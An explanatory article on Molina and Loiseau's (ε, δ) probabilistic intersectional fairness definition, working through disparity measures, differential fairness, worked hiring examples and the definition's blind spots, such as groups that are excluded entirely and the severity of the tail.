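# Probabilistic fairness guarantees: disparity bounds that may fail for a small share of the population

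## Disparity bounds and the problem of many groups

A disparity bound is a limit on how unequally a decision system may treat different groups of people. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies discrimination by automated systems, write these limits as inequalities that an auditor can check against data. For example, a bound may require that no group's chance of getting a loan fall below four-fifths of another group's. The usual bound applies to every group without exception. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, proposed a weaker one. Under their rule, called (ε, δ) fairness, a system may exceed the bound ε with probability at most δ when a prediction and a pair of groups are picked at random. They had in mind systems that an auditor would have to judge on more combinations of sex, ethnicity, age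 and other attributes than most datasets can cover.

### From equal rates to a bound

Suppose a company uses software to screen job applications. For each applicant, the software outputs either "shortlist" or "reject". Fairness papers call this output a prediction, even when it amounts to a decision. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, for which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. A group's rate for a prediction is the share of the group that receives it. If 200 women apply and the software shortlists 50, the women's shortlisting rate is 25% and their rejection rate is 75%.

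Statistical parity requires that all groups receive each classification at the same rate. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express this as a requirement that the people who receive any given classification have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. If women are 40% of the applicants, they must also be 40% of the shortlist and 40% of the rejections. An auditor can in principle check this condition without assuming anything about the underlying population, an advantage that Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, attribute to statistical definitions in general.

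The standard complaint against parity is that it ignores qualifications. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, reply that measured differences in merit between groups often come from unfair social processes, so a system that reproduces those differences also reproduces the unfairness. They concede that equal rates may be the wrong target where groups differ for legitimate reasons, such as which university department people choose to apply to. Other criteria compare error rates instead, for example how often the software rejects applicants who would have done the job well. Most of what follows also applies to error rates.

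Exactly equal rates are rarely possible. Suppose 7 women and 10 men apply. The software can shortlist both groups at the same rate only by shortlisting everybody or nobody, because no other whole number out of 7 gives the same rate as a whole number out of 10. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, note that most studies therefore allow some slack, requiring only that the rates differ by no more than a set amount.

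Measuring a disparity by subtraction, the obvious choice, can mislead. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts reoffending and wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as high-risk. The difference of one percentage point seems harmless, but Black people are twice as likely to be wrongly labeled. Yeh and colleagues also prove that the difference can never be greater than the ratio gap, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger. A cap on the ratio gap therefore also caps the difference, while a small difference is compatible with almost any ratio. When they asked five sets of researchers why they had used differences, all five answered that earlier papers had done so.

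Ratios also have a drawback, because they don't reflect the absolute size of a disparity. Chances of two in ten thousand and one in ten thousand have the same ratio as chances of 80% and 40%, but few people would call the two disparities equally serious. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend using the ratio by default, unless there is a reason not to in a particular application.

A raw ratio also depends on which group goes on top: 25% over 50% is 0.5, and 50% over 25% is 2. Molina and Loiseau remove this asymmetry by taking the natural logarithm, which turns the two numbers into −0.693 and +0.693, and then dropping the sign. Write r(y, a) for the rate at which group a receives prediction y. The disparity between groups a and b for that prediction is

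u(y, a, b) = | ln [ r(y, a) / r(y, b) ] |

Equal rates give a disparity of 0, and there is no upper limit.

| Lower rate as a share of the higher | Disparity |
|---|---|
| 1 (equal rates) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 1/3 | 1.099 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0 | infinite |

The largest disparity that a rule accepts as ordinary is ε (epsilon). A familiar benchmark for it is the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* stresses that this is a crude screening test and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. The ratio of 0.8 is still a convenient reference value, and corresponds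 to ε = −ln 0.8, or about 0.223.

The disparity bound doesn't match the four-fifths rule exactly, because the rule concerns only selection, whereas the disparity covers every prediction, including rejection. A worked example from Foulds and colleagues happens to show the difference. An imaginary university admits 273 of 350 applicants of gender A (78.0%) and 289 of 350 of gender B (82.6%). The lower admission rate is 94% of the higher, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the university rejects 22.0% of gender A and 17.4% of gender B, and the disparity between those two rates is 0.233, slightly above the limit that corresponds to four-fifths. When a system accepts most people, a small relative difference in acceptance rates can mean a much larger one in rejection rates.

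### Fair on each attribute, unfair where they meet

So far each comparison has involved one attribute. People in a marginal group share a value on one protected attribute, such as all women, while people in an intersectional group share a value on each of several. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of white women older than 60. The word "intersectional" comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that considering racism and sexism separately misses some of the harms Black women face.

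A system can treat men and women alike, and young and old alike, yet still treat young women and old men differently. Molina and Loiseau show this with a small example that uses two yes-or-no attributes. In a screening version of it, the attributes are sex and age, and 160 people apply, 40 in each of the four combinations.

| Shortlisted | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 40 of 80 |
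| Women | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 40 of 80 |
| Both sexes | 40 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 80 of 160 |

The software shortlists half the men and half the women, and half the younger applicants and half the older ones. Both marginal disparities are 0, so theware would pass any audit that checks one attribute at a time. But a younger woman has a 75% chance of being shortlisted and a younger man has a 25% chance. The worst-case disparity u*, the largest disparity over all predictions and all pairs of groups, is therefore ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10, which is roughly five times the four-fifths benchmark.

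Sex and age are statistically independent in this applicant pool, so the association between them on the shortlist comes from the software's predictions. Of the 80 people shortlisted, 30 are younger women, whereas independence would give 20. Separate totals by sex and by age cannot reveal this association.

Kearns and colleagues give a starker example, a classifier that accepts all black men and all white women and nobody else. Each sex and each race has an acceptance rate of 50%, but the rate for black women is zero, so the disparity is infinite. They call this fairness gerrymandering. It can arise unintentionally, since standard learning methods produced similar violations on real data in their experiments. The best-known real case is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial image classifiers. According to Němeček and colleagues, the disparities it found at the intersections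 of gender and skin tone exceeded the sum of the disparities for gender and skin tone separately. They add that recent bias audits still mostly leave intersections out.

### A bound for every pair of groups

The direct remedy is to compare the intersectional groups themselves. Foulds and colleagues do this with a criterion they call differential fairness. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every prediction y and every pair of intersectional groups a and b that occur in the population,

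e^(−ε) ≤ r(y, a) / r(y, b) ≤ e^ε

In logarithms, this condition is u* ≤ ε. (The full definition requires the inequality to hold under every distribution in a set of plausible population distributions; when the population is known, the set has one member.) The smallest ε for which the shortlisting example satisfies the condition is ln 3, which allows one group to be up to three times as likely as another to get a particular result.

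The name echoes differential privacy, a standard for limiting what published results reveal about individuals, and the criterion similarly limits what an outcome reveals about a person's group. Someone who learns only that an applicant made the shortlist can revise the odds that the applicant belongs to one group rather than another by a factor of at most e^ε. In the example, the odds that a younger applicant is a woman rather than a man start at 1 to 1 and become 3 to 1 once it is known that the applicant was shortlisted.

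Unlike one-attribute checks, differential fairness has the property that if the bound holds between all the intersectional groups, it also holds between the marginal groups, with the same ε. This is because a marginal group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of the intersectional groups inside it, so it cannot lie outside their range. For example, women's 50% lies between the 75% of younger women and the 25% of older women. At the imaginary university, which also records two races, the disparity is 0.233 by gender and 0.867 by race, but 1.511 across the four combinations. The largest figure again comes from refusals, as the university turns away 6 of 87 applicants in one combination and 25 of 80 in another.

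The inequality does not include group size. Foulds and colleagues left it out on purpose, because discrimination often hits small minorities hardest, and a rule that gave them less weight would protect them least. For each prediction, u* therefore depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates. An auditor has to find both, and either could be a tiny fraction of the population.

### How the groups multiply

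Comparing intersectional groups quickly becomes hard because each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Ten such attributes give 2^10 = 1,024 groups and more than half a million pairs. Molina and Loiseau say that discrimination is typically prohibited on 10 to 20 attributes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give over a million groups.

The number of groups grows faster when attributes have more than two values. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count the groups for a European list of protected attributes: three yes-or-no attributes, gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds, and twelve nationalities or localities. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups. They say the figure may be conservative because Europe has more than nine ethnic groups and more than twelve nationalities, and because they left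 out age, which the law also protects. Five age bands would bring the total to 12,960.

As the number of groups grows, the number of people stays the same, so the groups get smaller. If 10,000 people apply to the company, 2,592 groups have an average of fewer than four applicants each, and many would have even fewer because real populations are unevenly distributed. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) shows this decline in the Adult dataset, a collection of American census records from 1994 that fairness researchers often use. When the people are divided by gender alone, the smaller group has 9,216 members. Adding nationality reduces the smallest group to 963, and then adding race reduces it to 5. With all three attributes, the median group still has 172 members, so most groups remain measurable while a few have almost no members.

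An auditor can learn very little about a group from five applicants. If the group's true shortlisting rate is 25%, there is a 24% chance that all five are rejected. The observed rate is then zero, and the estimated disparity against any group with a shortlisted member is infinite. If the group has no applicants, the observed rate is zero divided by zero, so the disparity is undefined. Statistical models can fill such gaps, but the estimates then depend partly on the models' assumptions.

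Even a large dataset can be too small to compute u* exactly across many attributes. Molina and Loiseau chose the 1990 US census, which has 2,458,285 records, for this calculation. They trained a classifier to predict poverty, but some combinations of group and prediction were still empty. To get a usable value, they had to limit the calculation to sets of eight attributes at a time.

Kearns and colleagues observe that no rule can demand equal treatment for every conceivable subset of people, since any imperfect system is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Differential fairness considers only groups defined by combinations of listed attributes. That limit is principled, but it still leaves thousands of groups. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that the criterion covers all groups whatever their size and therefore suffers from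 sparse data.

Complete data would remove only half of the difficulty. Suppose the company knew the true rates of all 2,592 groups, and its software treated 2,591 of them identically but shortlisted the last, a handful of people, at half the usual rate. The largest disparity for the shortlist prediction would be ln 2, about 0.693. It would be the same if the system halved the rate for half of all applicants. Some would say differential fairness should give both systems the same value for this prediction, because each person in the small group is wronged as badly as anyone in the larger one. Others would say a measure of unfairness should reflect how many people are affected. They disagree about whether a bound must hold for every group or may fail for a few.

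## The (ε, δ) definition, step by step

Molina and Loiseau allow the disparity bound to fail for a small share of the population, and they define the limit on that share using a random draw. They don't list exempt groups or set a minimum group size.

### The random draw

The draw has three steps.

1. Draw a prediction, written Ŷ, with the same frequency as the system issues it. If the software shortlists 48% of applicants, "shortlist" comes up with probability 0.48.
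2. From the people who received this prediction, draw two, independently of each other, and note their intersectional groups, A and A′.
3. Compute the disparity between the rates at which those two groups receive the prediction. The result is the random unfairness, U = u(Ŷ, A, A′).

Definition 2.2 in Molina and Loiseau's paper then calls a system (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if

Pr(U > ε) ≤ δ

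(They speak of drawing groups, each with a probability equal to its share of the people who received the prediction. This comes to the same thing as drawing people.)

Picking a prediction by its frequency, and then a random person who received it, is the same as picking a person at random from the whole applicant pool. So an auditor could pick one applicant at random, pick another from everyone who got the same result, and compare how often their groups get that result. If both applicants were shortlisted, the auditor would check whether one's group is shortlisted much less often than the other's.

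The probability concerns only this draw. Definition 2.2 takes the groups' true rates as given, so δ does not depend on the size or quality of a dataset and is not a confidence level. A δ of 0.02 means that 2% of random comparisons may exceed ε, not that an audit has a 2% chance of being wrong. Showing from limited data that a system satisfies the definition is a separate problem.

At δ = 1 the rule requires nothing. At δ = 0 it forbids every disparity above ε that the draw can produce. This is the same as differential fairness if each prediction goes to at least some members of every group. The condition is needed because the draw cannot pick a group for a prediction that nobody in that group receives. Useful values of δ are small but above 0.

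### An example with three groups

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the company, of whom 60% belong to group A, 39% to group B and 1% to group C. The software shortlists 50% of group A, 45% of group B and 10% of group C.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rejected | Share of shortlist | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 63.0% | 57.3% |
| B | 3,900 | 1,755 | 2,145 | 36.8% | 41.0% |
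| C | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 4,765 | 5,235 | 100% | 100% |

Take the comparison between A and C on the shortlist. The draw gives "shortlist" with probability 0.4765. The next person drawn comes from A with probability 3,000/4,765 and the one after that from C with probability 10/4,765. They could also come up in the opposite order, which doubles the chance. The probability of this comparison is therefore

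0.4765 × 2 × (3,000/4,765) × (10/4,765) = 0.00126

and its disparity is ln(0.50/0.10) = ln 5, or 1.609. The same calculation for every other pair gives the whole distribution of U, here with the largest disparities at the top.

| Prediction | Groups drawn | Their rates | Disparity | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | A and C | 50%, 10% | 1.609 | 0.00126 | 0.00126 |
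| Shortlist | B and C | 45%, 10% | 1.504 | 0.00074 | 0.00200 |
| Reject | A and C | 50%, 90% | 0.588 | 0.01032 | 0.01231 |
| Reject | B and C | 55%, 90% | 0.492 | 0.00738 | 0.01969 |
| Shortlist | A and B | 50%, 45% | 0.105 | 0.22099 | 0.24067 |
| Reject | A and B | 50%, 55% | 0.095 | 0.24585 | 0.48652 |
| Either | Same group twice | equal | 0 | 0.51348 | 1 |

The worst-case disparity u* is 1.609, more than seven times the four-fifths benchmark of 0.223, so the software fails differential fairness. Under Definition 2.2, the result depends on δ. The top four rows have disparities above 0.223, and their total probability is about 0.0197, so the software passes at δ = 0.02 and fails at δ = 0.01.

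All four of those rows involve group C, which has only 1% of the applicants but adds nearly 2% to the tail, almost all that δ = 0.02 allows. The draw picks two people, each with a 1% chance of coming from C, and those chances add up to 2%. The exact figure is slightly lower because sometimes both people come from C, and then there is no disparity between them. As a rule of thumb, a small group that the system treats very differently from everyone else, on every prediction, adds about twice its share of the population to the tail. If C had 1.1% of the applicants, and B correspondingly fewer, the tail would grow to about 2.2% and the software would fail at δ = 0.02 with the same rates.

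A pass does not reveal which group is in the tail. The table shows that it is group C here, but someone told only that the software is (0.223, 0.02) fair learns nothing about that group. This is partly why Němeček and colleagues, who wanted to find and describe the groups that a system treats unfairly, used other criteria.

Small changes in the wording of the definition can also change the verdict. In their survey, Gohar and Cheng write Pr(U ≥ ε) where Molina and Loiseau have Pr(U > ε), and they add that the two groups must be different. Molina and Loiseau's original wording is the better one to use. Requiring different groups means discarding every draw that lands on the same group twice, which leaves only 48.7% of draws. The tail then rises from 1.97% of all draws to 4.05% of the remaining ones, so the software would fail at δ = 0.02. The change from > to ≥ matters when a disparity exactly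 equals ε. For example, with ε set at the gap between A and B on the shortlist, 2% of draws are violations under the original wording and 24% under the survey's. At ε = 0, the survey's wording would fail even a perfectly equal system, because U would always equal ε.

### From one threshold to a curve

Choosing ε first and then looking up the probability of exceeding it is one way to use the distribution of U. An auditor can also start from δ and ask for the smallest ε at which the system passes. Molina and Loiseau define this number as

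ε*(δ) = min { ε : Pr(U > ε) ≤ δ }

and call it the δ-probabilistic unfairness. In statistical terms, it is the (1 − δ)-quantile of U. To find it, line up all the draws from the largest disparity to the smallest, discard the worst ones until their total probability would go over δ, and take the largest disparity that remains. In the table above, this is the disparity in the first row whose running total is greater than δ.

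For the screening software, ε*(0.02) is 0.105. The four rows that involve C have a total probability of 0.01969, which is less than 0.02, so we can discard them all, and the largest remaining disparity is between A and B. At δ = 0.01, we can discard both shortlist comparisons with C but not the rejection comparison between A and C, so ε*(0.01) is 0.588. At δ = 0.001, we can't discard any rows, so ε*(0.001) is 1.609, the same as u*.

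With a finite number of groups, ε*(δ) rises in jumps as δ shrinks. In this example it stays at 0.105 for every δ from 0.24 down to 0.0197, then jumps to 0.492. An auditor who reports only ε*(0.02) would conclude that the software treats groups nearly equally, while one who reports only ε*(0.019) would find it far outside the four-fifths limit. A single (ε, δ) pair can fail to show how close the system is to such a jump.

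Molina and Loiseau therefore suggest comparing systems by their whole curves if one does not want to commit to a single value of δ. If one system's curve lies below another's at every δ, it is reasonable to call the first system fairer. Statisticians call this relationship first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the system with the lower curve is no more likely to exceed any given disparity threshold.

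The curves often cross. Suppose the company considers replacement software that shortlists 50% of A and 35% of both B and C. Its disparity is 0.357 on the shortlist, with probability 0.191, 0.262 among the rejections, with probability 0.279, and otherwise zero.

| δ | ε*(δ), original software | ε*(δ), replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.609 | 0.357 |
| 0.01 | 0.588 | 0.357 |
| 0.02 | 0.105 | 0.357 |
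| 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 | 0.095 | 0.262 |

The replacement's curve is lower when δ is below about 0.02, and the original's is lower from there up to about 0.47. The replacement raises group C's shortlisting rate from 10% to 35%, but the 3,900 members of B do worse. Even with both curves, the company has to decide how much a severe disparity for 100 people matters compared with a moderate one for thousands.

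One could still rank the two by the mean of U, which is also the area under the curve. The mean is 0.060 for the original software and 0.141 for the replacement, so the original would rank better. Molina and Loiseau mention the mean only in passing, noting that it can never exceed u*, and consider it weaker than a statement about the tail.

The curve also exists in some cases where u* is infinite and therefore uninformative. Molina and Loiseau consider ten continuous attributes (such as exact age rather than age bands) and a numerical prediction, all following a joint normal distribution. They compare probability densities because any exact value of a continuous prediction has probability zero. The average prediction changes linearly with the attributes, so a sufficiently extreme combination of attributes makes the density of any given prediction arbitrarily low. The ratio between two groups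 then has no upper limit, and u* is infinite even for ordinary distributions. Extreme combinations are rare, however, so ε*(δ) is finite for every δ above zero. Two such systems can have different curves even though u* is infinite for both.

### Counting people instead of pairs

In a variant of Definition 2.2, δ is a share of the population, so a δ of 0.02 means that at most 2% of people face a disparity above ε. δ does not have this meaning in Definition 2.2 itself.

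The variant compares each group with the whole population instead of with another group. Himmelreich and colleagues treat comparison with the whole population as the typical form of fairness criteria in general. Write r(y) for the share of all applicants who receive prediction y. The disparity for group a is then

u(y, a) = | ln [ r(y, a) / r(y) ] |

Since there is no second group, the auditor draws only one person. U is the disparity that this person's group faces for the result the person received. If Pr(U > ε) ≤ δ, each of n people drawn from the population faces a disparity above ε with probability at most δ, so the expected number of people who face such a disparity is at most nδ.

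In the three-group example, the overall shortlisting rate is 47.65% and the overall rejection rate 52.35%. Groups A and B are within 0.06 of both averages. The disparity for C is 1.561 for shortlisting and 0.542 for rejection. The tail therefore consists only of the members of C, and its probability is exactly 0.01. The software passes at δ = 0.01 under this definition, although it fails under the pairwise one.

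Molina and Loiseau give the nδ reading to show what their notion means in practice, and say they compare groups with the overall rate only in that paragraph. Later descriptions omit this condition. Himmelreich and colleagues present the statement about nδ people as if it were the definition. Gohar and Cheng state the pairwise rule but describe δ as the expected size of the population that faces a disparity above ε. The mistake is understandable, because Molina and Loiseau introduce the pairwise definition with a loose remark about the expected size of the population that does not face too much discrimination.

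The pairwise definition limits a share of pairs, so reading it as a share of people gives a number that matches no set of people in the example. Multiplying the pairwise tail of 0.0197 by the 10,000 applicants gives 197, but C has only 100 members. Counting everyone whose group differs from some other group by more than ε gives all 10,000, since A and B both differ from C by that much.

The guarantee still implies something about individual applicants. Each applicant has a share, which is the proportion of people with the same result whose groups' rates differ from the applicant's group's rate by more than ε. The average share over all applicants equals Pr(U > ε). If this average is at most δ, then at most a fraction 2δ of applicants can have a share of one half or higher. In the example, the share is above 98% for every member of C and below 2% for everyone else.

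Conversely, a system that satisfies the population-average variant with ε and δ also satisfies the pairwise definition with 2ε and 2δ. Each of the two people drawn has a probability of at most δ of being more than ε from the average, and if neither is, their groups can differ by at most 2ε. A company that wants to make a promise about numbers of people can therefore use the average variant and still get a pairwise guarantee, though a looser one.

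Even where the nδ reading is valid, it gives an expected number, so the actual number can be higher. If the company receives 10,000 new applications from the same population, more than 100 will come from C nearly half the time. The expected number also depends on the mix of applicants. If more people from A apply, the overall shortlisting rate rises, and so does the measured disparity for C, even though the software treats every group as before.

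### One outcome, differences and error rates

The appendix to Molina and Loiseau's paper describes several other variants of the definition. They all keep the random draw but differ in who is in the tail and how much those people count toward δ.

Someone who cares only about the shortlist can leave out the rejections and require that the probability of a disparity above ε, given that both people drawn are on the shortlist, is at most δ. In the three-group example this probability is 0.0042, so the software passes easily at δ = 0.01. The same check on rejections gives 0.0338, so the software fails even at δ = 0.02. The shortlist passes despite having the largest disparity because the draw picks each group in proportion to its share of the shortlist, and only 10 of the 4,765 people on it are from C. The original definition combines the two figures, weighted by how often the software issues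 each prediction.

Another option is to subtract the rates instead of dividing them. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap between two groups is then the same for both outcomes: 0.05 between A and B, 0.35 between B and C, and 0.40 between A and C. At a limit of 0.10, the tail is still 0.0197 because it consists of all the comparisons with C. But the curve loses detail, since a fivefold gap on the shortlist and a gap of less than twofold among the rejections both count as 0.40. Molina and Loiseau point out that with many attributes and models not designed to be fair, the worst-case difference will usually be close to its maximum of 1. It then does little to distinguish models.

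They combine subtraction with the population average in an artificial example of 991 groups. One group has 1% of the population and each of the others has 0.1%. Suppose a model selects everyone in the 1% group and half the members of every other group. The overall selection rate is 50.5%, so the 1% group is 0.495 from the average and everybody else is only 0.005 away. Now suppose that the model instead gives 495 of the small groups a selection rate of 100% and the other 495 a rate of zero. The overall rate is unchanged, but everyone is now at least 0.495 from the average. The worst-case difference barely moves, from 0.495 to 0.505, while ε*(0.01) goes from 0.005 to 0.505. (Molina and Loiseau print δ as 0.99 in this example, which appears to be a slip for 0.01.)

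Finally, the definition can use error rates. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) sets out four common criteria that differ only in which rate should be equal and which people are counted. For the screening software, they would be as follows.

| Criterion | Rate that should be equal | People who count |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) | Shortlisting | All applicants |
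| Equal opportunity | Shortlisting | Applicants who would do the job well |
| Predictive equality | Shortlisting | Applicants who would not |
| Accuracy parity | Wrong decisions | All applicants |

Yang and colleagues compare each intersectional group with the whole population, by subtraction or division, and require every group to stay within a limit they call δ. Their δ corresponds to ε here and is not a probability.

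The auditor can turn equal opportunity into a probabilistic rule by making the same draw from only the applicants who would do the job well. For accuracy parity, "right decision" and "wrong decision" replace "shortlist" and "reject". Molina and Loiseau note that the auditor can also use the true labels in the data instead of the predictions, which measures inequality in the data rather than in the model.

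Restricting the draw to some applicants also changes how much of δ a group can use up. Suppose half the members of A and B would do the job well, but only 10 of the 100 members of C would. C then makes up 0.2% of the 4,960 good candidates, and the probability that a comparison involves C is at most about 0.4%. Under equal opportunity, the software could treat those ten people in any way and still pass at δ = 0.01, provided the disparities between A and B stay within ε.

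## What the definition can miss

A system can satisfy Definition 2.2 and still treat some people very badly. Sometimes those people fall within the exception that the definition explicitly allows, as group C does in the three-group example. In other cases the disparity never shows up in the random draw. The calculations below are new and apply the definition to invented applicant pools, except where they are credited to a named paper.

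### Small groups

The doubling seen with group C in the three-group example is an upper limit for any set of groups. If the set makes up a share m of the applicants, each of the two people drawn comes from it with probability m, so the probability that at least one does is at most 2m.

Suppose all the other groups are within ε of each other on every prediction. Then U can exceed ε only on draws that involve the set, so Pr(U > ε) ≤ 2m. If m is at most δ/2, the system passes however it treats the people in the set, even if it rejects all of them.

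At δ = 0.02, this allowance covers 1% of the applicants. If 10,000 people apply and belong to 2,592 groups, 1% is 100 people, or about 26 groups of average size. Molina and Loiseau use δ = 0.1 in their census experiments, which would let a classifier make any decisions about groups that together contain almost 123,000 of the 2.46 million people in the data. The allowance shrinks if disparities between the larger groups use up part of δ.

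Molina and Loiseau criticize an earlier rule by Kearns and colleagues for failing to protect tiny groups. That rule multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that, with a limit of 0.01, it places essentially no constraint on the treatment of any group below 1% of the population. Definition 2.2 has a similar cutoff at δ/2, but it applies to the small groups' combined share of the population, whereas the older rule exempts each small group separately. Himmelreich and colleagues still object that Definition 2.2 permits severe discrimination against a few people and so doesn't apply equality consistently.

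### Total exclusion

Even a group much larger than δ/2 isn't safe, because a group can't be drawn for a prediction that none of its members receive.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1,000 of them belong to group D. The software never shortlists anyone from D, and it shortlists 5% of the other 9,000, which is 450 people. If the draw gives "shortlist", both people come from outside D and the disparity is 0. If it gives "reject", one of them may come from D. D's rejection rate is 100% and everyone else's is 95%, so the disparity is then ln(1/0.95) = 0.051. U never exceeds 0.051, so the software passes the four-fifths benchmark of 0.223 at δ = 0, the strictest setting, even though the worst-case disparity u* is infinite.

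The size of the excluded group does not affect whether a system passes. A company could reject every woman who applies and shortlist 10% of the men. U would never exceed ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, so the company would pass at δ = 0 even if most applicants were women. A system can exclude any share of the applicants and still pass at ε = 0.223 and δ = 0, as long as it treats the rest alike and shortlists at most 20% of them. The four-fifths rule would flag all these cases, since a selection rate of zero is less than four-fifths of any other rate.

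The variant that compares each group with the whole applicant pool doesn't help, because it uses only the result each person received, and everyone in D was rejected. Their rejection rate of 100% is close to the overall rate of 95.5%, so the disparity is 0.046. The expected number of people who face a disparity above 0.223 is therefore zero, even though 1,000 people had no chance of being shortlisted.

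Molina and Loiseau's notion can come as close as desired to a worst-case bound only if every group receives every prediction with a probability above zero, as in their census experiments. They state that it can because ε*(δ) tends to u* as δ goes to zero, but in the example with group D, ε*(δ) tends to 0.051 and u* is infinite.

The condition may offer little protection even when it holds. The next table shows what happens if the software shortlists a few people from D and still shortlists 5% of everyone else.

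| D's shortlisting rate | People shortlisted from D | Disparity on the shortlist | Pr(U > 0.223) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 0.511 | 0.0056 |
| 2% | 20 | 0.916 | 0.0038 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.609 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3.912 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

For example, at a rate of 0.1% the shortlist has 451 people, one of them from D. The draw gives "shortlist" with probability 0.0451 and then picks the person from D and someone else with probability 2 × (1/451) × (450/451). The probability of both is about 0.0002. The limit of ε*(δ) is now u*, as it should be, but an auditor would have to set δ below 0.0002 to notice.

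The table also shows that the tail shrinks as the treatment of D gets worse. At δ = 0.005, the software fails if it shortlists 3% of D and passes if it shortlists 2%. Himmelreich and colleagues stress that fairness metrics create incentives, because people who want a fairer model will try to improve its score. Under this definition, a company that narrowly fails could improve its score and pass by rejecting more people from the group it already disadvantages.

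To fix this, the auditor has to change the draw in two ways: look only at the favorable outcome, and pick the two people from all applicants, not just from those who received that outcome. The case in which D is never shortlisted shows that neither change is enough on its own.

| Outcome checked | People drawn from | Pr(U > 0.223) |
|---|---|---|
| Either, by frequency (Definition 2.2) | Those who received it | 0 |
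| Shortlist only | Those who received it | 0 |
| Either, by frequency | All applicants | 0.0081 |
| Shortlist only | All applicants | 0.18 |

The second row uses the one-outcome variant from Molina and Loiseau's appendix, which doesn't solve the problem. In the last row, the probability is the chance that one person comes from D and the other doesn't, which is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. It is the same for every rate in the earlier table, so making D worse off no longer helps the company. The probability in the third row is low because the software shortlists so few people that the draw rarely involves the shortlist.

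The repair requires someone to decide which outcome is favorable. It also needs a convention for rates of zero, since a ratio with a zero denominator is undefined. The natural choice is to call the disparity infinite if only one of the two rates is zero, and 0 if both are. The repaired rule still has the δ/2 allowance, so at δ = 0.02 the company could exclude 1% of the applicants completely.

### How bad the tail is

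The definition counts the draws that exceed ε but does not measure by how much. In the three-group example, the software shortlists 10% of group C. If it shortlisted 1% instead, ε*(0.02) would stay at 0.105, because all the comparisons with C would still fit within the 2% of draws that the auditor discards.

Banks have faced the same problem in measuring financial risk. For a long time their standard measure was value at risk, which is a quantile of the loss distribution. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for bank regulation, describes it as a measure of the worst expected loss at a given confidence level. If a bank's daily value at risk at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on 1% of days. The figure is the same whether the losses on those days average $11 million or $1 billion. ε*(δ) is the value at risk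 of U at the level 1 − δ.

Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, list this blindness to severity among the main criticisms of value at risk. The usual remedy is expected shortfall, the average of the losses in the tail. The Basel Committee switched from value at risk to expected shortfall in its 2016 framework for market risk, in order to capture "tail risk". The corresponding measure for U is the average height of the ε* curve between 0 and δ:

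tail average at δ = (1/δ) × ∫₀^δ ε*(t) dt

In the three-group example at δ = 0.02, this means averaging the disparity over the worst 2% of draws. The four comparisons with C contribute 0.01283 in total (the sum of each disparity times its probability). The comparison between A and B accounts for the remaining 0.03% of draws and contributes 0.00003. Dividing the sum of these contributions by 0.02 gives 0.643, about six times ε*(0.02).

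Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warn that common definitions of expected shortfall agree for continuous distributions but can differ when a distribution has jumps, as U does with a finite number of groups. One common definition averages all losses at or above the quantile. In the example, this would include every shortlist comparison between A and B, which make up 22% of draws, and lower the result from 0.643 to 0.150.

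Because the ε* curve never rises as δ grows, the tail average can't be less than ε*(δ). A system whose tail average at δ is at most ε is therefore (ε, δ) fair and also limits the average disparity in its tail, although averaging doesn't fix problems with the draw.

| C's shortlisting rate | ε*(0.02) | Tail average, original draw | Tail average, repaired draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.643 | 1.553 |
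| 1% | 0.105 | 0.666 | 3.833 |
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.643 | infinite |

With the original draw, the tail average is the same to three decimals whether the software shortlists a tenth of group C or none of it. As C's rate falls, the shortlist disparities grow but occur less often, and at zero only the smaller disparities among the rejections remain. With the repaired draw, the tail average rises as C's rate falls, as it should. But it becomes infinite when a group is excluded entirely, so it is then the same for systems that exclude different numbers of people.

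Molina and Loiseau do give one inequality that involves severity:

E[U] ≤ ε + δu*

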